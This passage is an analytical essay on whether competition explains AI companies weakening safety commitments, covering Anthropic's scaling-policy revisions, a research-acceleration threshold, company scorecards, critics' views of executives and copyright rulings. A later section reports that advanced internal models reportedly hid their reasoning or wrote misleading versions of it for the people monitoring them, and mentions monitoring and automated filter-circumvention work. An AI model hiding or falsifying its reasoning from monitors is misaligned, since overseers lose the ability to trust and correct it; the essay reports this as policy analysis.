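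Two of the three reasons would apply even to a company with no competitors, because its tests would be just as ambiguous and the highest security standard as far out of reach. Competition gives a company more to lose by waiting for the tests or safeguards to improve. A monopolist that waited would lose only time and revenue, while Anthropic also expected to lose its competitive position.

The footnote already dealt with rivals, so they were not the whole problem. Williams and Freund explain that relying on the footnote would have been awkward because Anthropic would have had to argue each time that its own model added little danger, and would have had a motive to believe this even when it was false. The old policy also discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund first reacted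 negatively to the change, but they conclude that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company would not honour. They worry that other developers will cite the change while offering nothing in return.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters against help with biological weapons, which it had activated in May 2025. It promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's protections that prove more effective, if the cost is comparable. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding.

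The record on these newer promises is good so far. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals, including the launch of several ambitious security projects (Anthropic, 2026). Another goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose the goals and graded its own results, and a promise to build something is easier to keep than a promise to stop.

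Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 of 8 July is the current one, according to the company's policy page, last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). That version does not restore the promise to pause, and an appendix sets out commitments that depend on competitors.

### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

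The new policy faced its first serious test on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its stock market filing, that it had met one of the policy's thresholds. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years' worth of progress into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects of future models.

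The policy does not require Anthropic to stop at this point. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all its critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats from people or models. It also plans further security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Stricter measures appear only among the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause at a similarly measured threshold unless it had stronger safeguards ready, although it had never fully defined those safeguards.

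The same episode supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. A promise to halt a trillion-dollar business would have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, as measured by the company that stood to lose the money.

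Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode includes version 3 in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct. He also lists the separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties, which he says contains nothing binding on models the company uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply from Dario Amodei, who defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. That is a different reason from competition, since a company might want flexibility in any market.

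### Meta, xAI and Zhipu

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Meta published its framework a week before the deadline. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commits Meta to stop developing a model that reaches "critical" risk if the company can't reduce the danger. It reserves that label for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe such as a large biological attack, so the label wouldn't apply if a competitor's model already offered the same help. Meta's definition of critical risk therefore depends on what its rivals do, and a reader is less likely to notice this in a definition than in a separate clause like OpenAI's.

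Meta has also retreated from a promise about openness. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that the company was committed to releasing its models for anyone to download, and argued that this was safer than secrecy. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. The change would also suit Meta commercially, since releasing a model for free lets competitors see how it works. Either motive could have led Meta to change its position, so outsiders can't tell from the change which one mattered.

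xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of SpaceX, published only a draft by the Paris deadline. The draft covered future systems that the company was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published the finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August. One of its criteria for releasing a model is that it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models make statements that contradict what they otherwise treat as true. A model could meet that standard and still lie in 49% of the test's cases.

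Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories, had published no safety framework when the Paris summit opened. Competition could explain why a lab writes a weak framework, but it is a poor explanation for writing none, because the work takes a few people a few months and doesn't delay any model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published theirs.

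### Restraint that cost something

A company's commitment to a promise is easier to judge when keeping it is expensive. In February 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with every defence contractor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

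This happened in the same week as version 3 of the scaling policy. Within four days, Anthropic gave up one promise because rivals would not match it and kept another even though a rival was ready to take the business. Anthropic faced competition both times, so competition alone can't explain the difference. The size of the likely losses can explain some of it. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers through a long pause, while the refusal put only part of its revenue at risk. The refusal also won the company admirers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend.

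Two months later Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave it first to selected organisations that could use it to fix their software. Amodei lists this delay among decisions from the past year that he says improved safety and hurt the company commercially. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the list also includes the dispute with the Department of War, support for California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, very strict filters on biology, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

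Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions had serious downsides but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make them, sometimes in ways the public can't see. The government certainly forced the company to act once, in June 2026, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. It then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Government-imposed restraint is not evidence of a company's principles, and a company that expects to be restrained gives up less by restraining itself first.

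Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, and accepted that this made the model worse at hacking. One model is weak evidence of how Chinese developers behave in general.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and other projects. Amodei wrote that no accident or security breach had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months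 apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving methods and running smaller experiments, so the next model will benefit from better training methods.

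Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this promise to have more effect, although it sounds smaller. He estimates that keeping it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait directly slows the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next, and it applies again with every model.

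Amodei and Lifland measure different things, and both may be right. Six weeks may be a large part of a company's lead and still give the public very little extra time. It is also unclear how much Anthropic sacrificed. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage. They may also have welcomed other parts of the same essay, or been buying back in after a bad week.

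A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone could know the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and be spending the usual interval on the later stages of training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover. An evaluator inside the company could check whether the pause was real by comparing what the computers were doing in December with the plan from before the decision.

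### What the published scores measure

Scoring many companies at once guards against choosing only the examples that suit an argument. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024, counting only publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

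A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise. A company may guard its weights well without saying so, and security teams have some reason to disclose little. But the companies made this promise to the public, which has no way to know whether 11 of them kept it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies using public documents and a questionnaire. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. It gave xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over very advanced AI. The grades reflect the panel's opinion of what companies should do, so a company that has kept all its promises can still get a low grade.

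*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and how those models are used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index added new indicators and new companies such as xAI, which scored 14. IBM scored 95. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after a model's release.

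Competition is a plausible cause of that pattern, because details about data and computing power would help rivals. IBM's result fits this explanation, since IBM does not compete to build the most capable models and so gives rivals less useful information by publishing. But IBM also sells to banks and governments that demand documentation, which may be the real reason for its result.

All three studies miss information that companies don't publish. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a figure of "less than a factor of 2", while METR, which had the private figures, arrived at 1.97. A company can also avoid a lower compliance score by rewriting a promise before it would have to break it. Anthropic's promise to pause ended in February 2026, so failing to pause can no longer lower its score.

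### Does the record show "ethics suppression"?

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, a preprint from June 2026, tries to examine who holds power inside a company, beyond what its published documents show. It defines ethics suppression as a situation in which a company's formal ethical oversight has little effect on its decisions. This differs from ethics-washing because the people involved may be sincere. Reviewers lose influence when they can only advise, when they have less time for review, when responsibility is scattered across departments, or when managers put speed first. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that intense competition may weaken oversight even in companies with mature structures for it.

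The study cannot establish that competition weakens oversight, because it included only firms that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies over ethics. It would also have needed firms under little pressure, or the same firms in years when they faced less pressure. According to the preprint, its method is better suited to exploring organisations than to testing causes, but its conclusions rely on a causal claim throughout.

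Some of the study's evidence also predates the commercial race that the study treats as the cause. Its main example at Google is the departure of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT began that race. To support a claim about cuts to Google's ethics teams, it cites a 2019 Forbes article whose headline reports that Google closed an ethics board after employees protested. Those employees were objecting to the board itself, and no competitor was involved. The study counts both Google, where there was conflict, and Microsoft, where it finds little visible conflict, as examples of the danger, so the two cases do not test its theory.

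The preprint's test, whether a company's reviewers can delay a release, is better than checking whether the company has an ethics policy. By that test, Anthropic's version 3 is mixed. It removed the rule that would have stopped a release automatically, but it requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when the company goes ahead partly because its model adds little to existing dangers. A researcher with access to several labs could test the theory directly by counting how often safety reviewers delayed a model in the weeks after a rival's big release and comparing that with quieter months.

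## How do critics interpret what the executives say?

When a lab rewrites a promise and blames competition, outsiders cannot see the executives' motives, and critics disagree about them. Some think the executives sincerely want to win because they distrust one another. Others think that commercial interests have distorted their good intentions, that a moral theory leads them to take risks with people alive today, or that they exaggerate the danger to sell products and get favourable rules. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. Critics also object that, whatever the motive, nobody outside them agreed to what the companies are doing.

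### Executives who trust nobody else to win

The economist Tyler Cowen largely takes the executives at their word. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) draws on a review copy of Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* and takes the book's main theme to be the rivalry between Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Each thinks the other two cannot be trusted with very powerful AI, and so concludes that the world is safest if his own company wins. Cowen believes their professions of altruism, although winning would also serve their selfish interests. He thinks they worry about safety but are "all the more sincerely worried about not being the ones to win".

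Cowen's evidence is what the companies spend on computing power. Investment in computing kept increasing even as talk of a pause grew louder in September 2026, and Cowen thinks a theory that can't explain this spending has failed. The spending shows that the companies want to win, but not why, because a company that cared only about profit would sign the same contracts. Cowen also argues that the three men already have plenty of money, but their investors may still want more.

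CA23 takes a more alarming version of the same view. It infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use up its lead on alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. A company would need great faith in its own judgment to plan that. Amodei's public proposals rely on legislation and coordination instead, so CA23's account remains an inference.

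Cowen is not alarmed. He sees ordinary competition with unusually high stakes, and hopes the leading companies, including Meta and Google, will end up roughly even so that none of them dominates. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, a near tie is the most dangerous position, because a small lead leaves little room for precautions.

### Good intentions and commercial interests

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, though he does not say the same of Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". When Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, and he did not delay the sale. Karpf argues that every one of Amodei's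 proposals would benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise any that get in its way.

Part of this argument doesn't establish Anthropic's motives. If the law required every lab to do what Anthropic already does, Anthropic would have the least to change, whether it had adopted the practice from conviction or for advantage. A fairer test is what the company asks for when a rule would restrict its own business.

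In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. He concluded that business interests had won.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft put some ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, and that its risk thresholds came from California law. The draft would have overridden some state laws, but he said Anthropic wanted that only in exchange for a strong national standard and would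 revise the wording. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and Cimino thought that power needed such a safeguard against abuse.

Mowshowitz replied that courts can weigh harms against benefits when the danger is an unsafe factory, but that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He took the risk of abuse seriously, but thought Anthropic appeared to be putting its business first.

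The draft is better evidence for Karpf's view than any essay, because Anthropic wrote it for legislators and did not expect the public to read it. It isn't conclusive, because the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market that June, and even a company with excellent motives might want a judge involved next time.

### A moral theory that looks past people alive today

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, thinks the problem lies deeper than money. His essay, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), blames total utilitarianism, the version of utilitarianism that aims for the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. His argument has four steps:

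1. Total utilitarianism counts the pleasure and suffering of every sentient being equally and gives humans no priority.
2. If AI systems can feel, they may get more pleasure than people do from the same resources, and there could be far more of them.
3. The theory would then favour giving the resources to AI systems, and would accept some risk of human extinction to bring that about.
4. Many influential people at AI companies hold this theory or lean towards it.

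To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose that a future in which people stay safely in charge is worth 1 unit of wellbeing. An alternative has an even chance of ending in extinction, worth 0, or producing a cosmos full of blissful AI systems, worth 1,000. Its expected value is 500, so a total utilitarian who trusts the numbers would take the gamble, though most people would refuse it.

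Hendrycks cites a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives AI systems 99.99% of resources and people the other 0.01%. He thinks this shows utilitarians' priorities. People's share would still be large, since 0.01% of the Milky Way is at least 10 million stars. Hendrycks answers that nobody could control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose between people and AI systems would probably choose the AI systems.

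Hendrycks has weaker evidence for the fourth step. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that roughly 10% of people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be morally better than people, and that another 5% or so would accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates, and they cover everyone who works in AI rather than the people who run the labs. Hendrycks also lists marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has utilitarian roots. Such ties are poor evidence of what anyone believes.

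Joe Carlsmith is a better example of influence. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the funder, which has close ties to effective altruism, to help design Claude's character. His move shows that people from this circle help decide what values a model has. It doesn't show that they would accept human extinction for the sake of happy machines, and Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He worries about a dilemma in which they could not both guarantee human survival and maximize wellbeing. For example, voters might decide to keep people in control of everything, which some utilitarians might regard as a terrible loss for future AI systems.

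The people he describes have partly answered him, though mostly in other contexts. In November 2026, Amodei rejected the idea of letting AI govern and insisted on democratic control. Amodei also says he entered the field hoping to treat major diseases, including ones that had affected his family. Such treatments would benefit people, many of them already alive. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to prioritize human oversight during the present period, which would be an odd instruction from a company that planned to hand the future over to AI.

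A further, philosophical reply is that a superintelligence which escaped human control might pursue goals unrelated to anyone's wellbeing, including its own. Total utilitarians therefore have a strong reason to prevent such an escape, and effective altruists have warned about extinction for years. Total utilitarianism recommends replacing people with AI systems only if those systems can feel, would be happy and would stay happy, and nobody knows whether any of these conditions holds.

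Others in the industry have said things closer to what Hendrycks fears, but for different reasons. He quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said that human extinction would be "OK" if people were holding the universe back. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a recent post in which Musk said it was a good fate for humanity to be a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Hendrycks considers this thinking less dangerous than utilitarianism because it sounds callous and so persuades fewer people.

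### Rule without consent

Émile Torres, a longtime critic of these philosophies, also distrusts the executives' motives, but argues in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that their conduct is tyranny even if their motives are good. Torres points out that OpenAI and Anthropic promise a flourishing democracy once superintelligence arrives but have never asked the public whether to build it. If a fertiliser company announced that its new compound might kill everyone in North America, the authorities would rush to stop it, whatever the company hoped to achieve.

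The most telling evidence is Altman's 2016 statement to The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for people across much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that as an outsider, he would have wanted to know why the people involved got to decide what happened to him. Torres reports that no such board exists and that OpenAI's directors are mostly current and former executives, and calls the promise a lie. Altman may instead have meant the promise and later failed to keep it.

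Torres also cites a 2026 Pew study in which half of American adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, and only 10% said the reverse. Torres infers from this that voters would probably end the enterprise. That inference goes too far, since a person can worry about AI, use it every day and want the government to regulate it without banning it. Torres also attributes to Amodei a 25% chance that AI might kill everyone. Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which need not kill everyone.

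Defenders of the companies can reply that democracies rarely vote on inventions, that elected legislatures could stop AI development, and that Amodei has asked them to restrict it. This reply is serious, but the industry's heavy spending to influence who sits in those legislatures weakens it. The objection about consent also holds even if the executives are wise and kind, because good judgment does not give anyone the authority to take risks on behalf of strangers.

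### Whether the executives exaggerate the danger

Many critics suspect that the warnings are a business strategy. David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI" that, according to 404 Media, it was trying to force on the population through regulatory capture. Amodei responded that Anthropic was committed to American leadership in AI and supported start-ups.

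In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) suggests that the strategy could work by frightening the government into imposing regulations that rich companies can meet but new competitors cannot. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, similarly writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

A second version of the charge is that warnings of catastrophe attract customers and investors by making the product seem powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) calls this "doom marketing" and notes that Anthropic suggested a possible slowdown only days after filing confidentially to go public. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but Anthropic had issued warnings for years before the filing.

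*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives three replies to the claim in its title. First, researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Second, the executives issued the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei, for example, was already working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Third, he argues, such a plot would be incredibly stupid, because a company that tells governments its product could kill everyone is inviting them to take it away.

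These replies refute the idea that the companies invented the danger. They are less effective against LaBossiere's argument, because a company can believe in a danger and still ask for the remedy that hurts its competitors most. Critics can also think the executives are wrong without thinking they are dishonest. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less afraid of AI wiping out humanity than of people using it to oppress and kill one another.

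### Dissent from inside the labs

Employees know more than outside critics about whether the fear is genuine. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed more than 160 million times. Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, reports that Coxon also suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

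The political scientist Ian Bremmer was unimpressed and, in a reply quoted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), expressed surprise that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Six weeks is a short time to judge a company, but Coxon's three years in the field matter more for judging what researchers believe. The fear among Coxon's colleagues is also evidence against the marketing theory, because an executive who had made up the danger would have had to fool his own alignment lead.

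The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter that July were more cautious than Coxon, since they asked for the government's help without accusing their employers of recklessness. Their letter fits the executives' own account of the race better than Coxon's resignation does, because he blamed the companies for choices they were making.

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The most advanced models have reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety, or no longer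 understand how severe the risks are.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The staff sources are anonymous, so nobody can tell how representative they are. Their account supports Karpf more than Sacks, because they fear their employers will take the danger too lightly.

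One remedy under discussion is for labs to keep future frontier models for their own use. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would worsen the problem Torres complains about. A few companies would have sole use of the most powerful technology in the world, and outsiders would know even less about it.

### Nathan Calvin's list and Dario Amodei's

In October 2026, after the draft bill leaked, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. He listed nine things it had done, and Amodei answered at length on X with a list of his own. Mowshowitz summarises both lists. The table groups the items by person and does not match claims with replies.

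| Calvin: reasons for doubt | Amodei: costly decisions |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Support for California's SB 53 and other state laws |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Very strict filters against biological misuse |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The delayed release of Mythos |
| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
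| The end of the promise to pause | The dispute with the Department of War |
| A separate, weaker framework for legal compliance | Support for limits on chip exports |
| A letter to Congress that played down Claude's hacking incidents | No sales to companies based in China |
| The remark "you can't do safety from second place" | Detailed risk reports |
| The draft federal bill | A gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund |

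Amodei thanked Calvin for the criticism and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism almost daily. He called Calvin's first four items ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and defended the next two, the policy changes, as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from this part of the reply. But Amodei stood by the overall strategy and thought his own list "far outweigh[ed]" Calvin's.

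The dispute with the Department of War comes closest of Amodei's items to a costly signal, because Anthropic risked revenue and could not have counted on the public admiration that followed. The Mythos delay is also good evidence. Constantin reports that it lasted four months, a long time to withhold a product from paying customers, although a company that feared blame for a wave of cyberattacks might have waited too.

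Most of the other items have more than one plausible explanation. Turning away Chinese customers was expensive, but a company determined to beat Chinese labs would not want to supply them. Limits on chip exports hold back the same labs and cost Anthropic much less. SB 53 was a political risk, and Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version, but the law also binds its rivals. Strict biology filters annoy some legitimate customers but also protect the company from a disaster that could ruin it. The stock gift was expensive but is weak evidence of how Anthropic trains its models, and essays cost almost nothing to write.

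Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. A critic's case is stronger if a single motive explains all the decisions than if each one needs a different motive. Cowen's explanation does rather well by that standard, because someone who believes his company must win for the world's sake would both buy the chips and make sacrifices that preserve its reputation for care.

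Calvin's items are just as uneven as evidence. The first four concern chips and computing power, which any company in this market needs, so they fit every explanation. The letter to Congress is more informative. In it, Anthropic blamed the hacking incidents on a misconfiguration and not on "misaligned goals" in the model, an account it later walked back. A company that profited from fear would have had good reason to blame the model's goals. The letter is therefore evidence against the doom marketing theory and for Karpf's view that commercial interests shape what the company says.

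The remark about second place is almost a summary of Cowen's position. It also conflicts with Amodei's later footnote, where he accepts that a company can set an example without leading. Amodei conceded that Anthropic had handled the remark badly, but that does not settle whether he thinks it is true.

The two lists don't show which man is right, because they measure different things. Amodei's covers what Anthropic has given up, while Calvin's mostly covers how fast the company is moving and how little could stop it. A developer can make real sacrifices and still increase the danger, so even a perfect record of sacrifices would show only that its leaders are sincere.

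### Observations that would separate the explanations

A legal speed limit on AI development that ended Anthropic's lead would test Cowen's explanation that winning matters most to Amodei. If Amodei backed the limit even though it let Google catch up, Cowen would be wrong, and Amodei would have partly done what Nate Soares demands of anyone who claims to regret the race. If he supported limits only while Anthropic was ahead, Cowen would look right. Purchases of computing power would also become more informative under such a law, because a company that expected to slow down would need fewer new chips.

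Karpf predicts that Anthropic will revise its commitments when they become inconvenient. Cimino has publicly promised changes to the draft bill, so its next version is an early test. A version that made dangerous models easier to block would count against Karpf's prediction, especially if Anthropic kept supporting it after Congress began to take it seriously. Another test will come when an outside evaluator wants to publish something that could hurt Anthropic's share price.

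Testing Hendrycks's theory would require a case in which human control and the welfare of AI systems conflict. Labs may face such a case soon if evidence grows that models can suffer. An executive who mainly wants AI to cure diseases could accept a law that kept it permanently under human direction, but a committed total utilitarian would resist that law and might do so even if the public overwhelmingly supported it.

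Internal forecasts much calmer than the public warnings would be strong evidence that executives exaggerate, but the accounts given to Mills suggest the reverse. One test of the charge that they seek favourable rules is whether a large lab supports exempting small developers from the most expensive requirements, since a company trying to keep newcomers out would oppose the exemption.

Torres's criticism could be tested by whether the companies obeyed a public decision against them, such as a moratorium passed by an elected legislature, without moving the work to another country or paying to have the law repealed. Evidence about the executives' motives would not answer it.

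## Do courts, regulators and governments accept competition as an excuse?

Courts and regulators can often hold a company responsible for breaking a rule without deciding why the company broke it. An excuse helps only if the law recognises it. Neither of the two leading copyright rulings on AI training excused a company because it was keeping up with rivals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is still investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House, by contrast, has treated the race with China as a reason to have fewer rules.

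| Authority | Has decided | Still has to decide | Has only said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | Training on books was fair use in two cases, but keeping a pirated library was not | Whether four AI companies illegally agreed to slow down | Having to pay for books would not stop AI |
| FTC | Nothing yet against Anthropic or OpenAI | Whether either company broke consumer protection law | Companies cannot blame their AI agents |
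| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | OpenAI's directors must ignore profit on safety questions | | |
| White House | Federal policy should remove rules that slow American AI | | The companies' request for an antitrust exemption is "moat-digging" |

### Pirated books and the argument from necessity

The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic acquired millions of books. In early 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded a collection of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from a third collection. Anthropic knew that all three collections were pirated. According to the order, it could have bought books from many places but "preferred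 to steal them" to avoid what Dario Amodei called "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became wary of training on pirated books. It kept them, but spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which its contractors cut up and scanned.

Three authors sued, and Alsup ruled separately on three things the company had done:

- **Training Claude on the books** was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it put the books to a very different purpose.
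- **Scanning the printed books** was fair use because Anthropic had paid for them and only replaced paper copies with digital ones.
- **Keeping pirated copies** in a permanent, general-purpose library was not fair use.

Anthropic argued that the piracy was justified because the copies were at least reasonably necessary for training. Alsup observed that the company had resisted showing which copies it had trained on. He also found that it could have trained its models without these books, or any books, by spending more on writers, engineers and electricity. The copies therefore saved money but were not necessary, and claims that a lab had to break a rule to stay at the front often have this weakness.

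Competition is a poor explanation for these downloads, because all of them took place before ChatGPT started the commercial race in November 2022 and before Anthropic had released a product. Alsup's account of the facts also includes a comparison with a competitor that counts against Anthropic. In spring 2024 Anthropic asked major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse, while another large technology company reached an agreement with one of them.

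Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He opens his opinion by saying that companies are "racing" to build generative AI and have been "unable to resist the temptation" to use protected works without permission or payment. He treated this as a description of events and gave it no weight as a defence.

Meta had tried harder than Anthropic to obey the rule. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But individual authors usually held the rights, no organisation could sell them collectively, and only one publisher proposed a price. In spring 2023, after the question had reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen books it had downloaded the previous October. It then abandoned the licensing effort.

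Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and $100 million is about 0.02% of the lower figure. He reasoned that if the books were as necessary as the companies said, the companies would find a way to pay for them. This is a good answer to the claim that copyright would end AI development, but a less complete answer to OpenAI's warning about China, because even a cost that a company can easily afford may give an advantage to a competitor that does not pay it.

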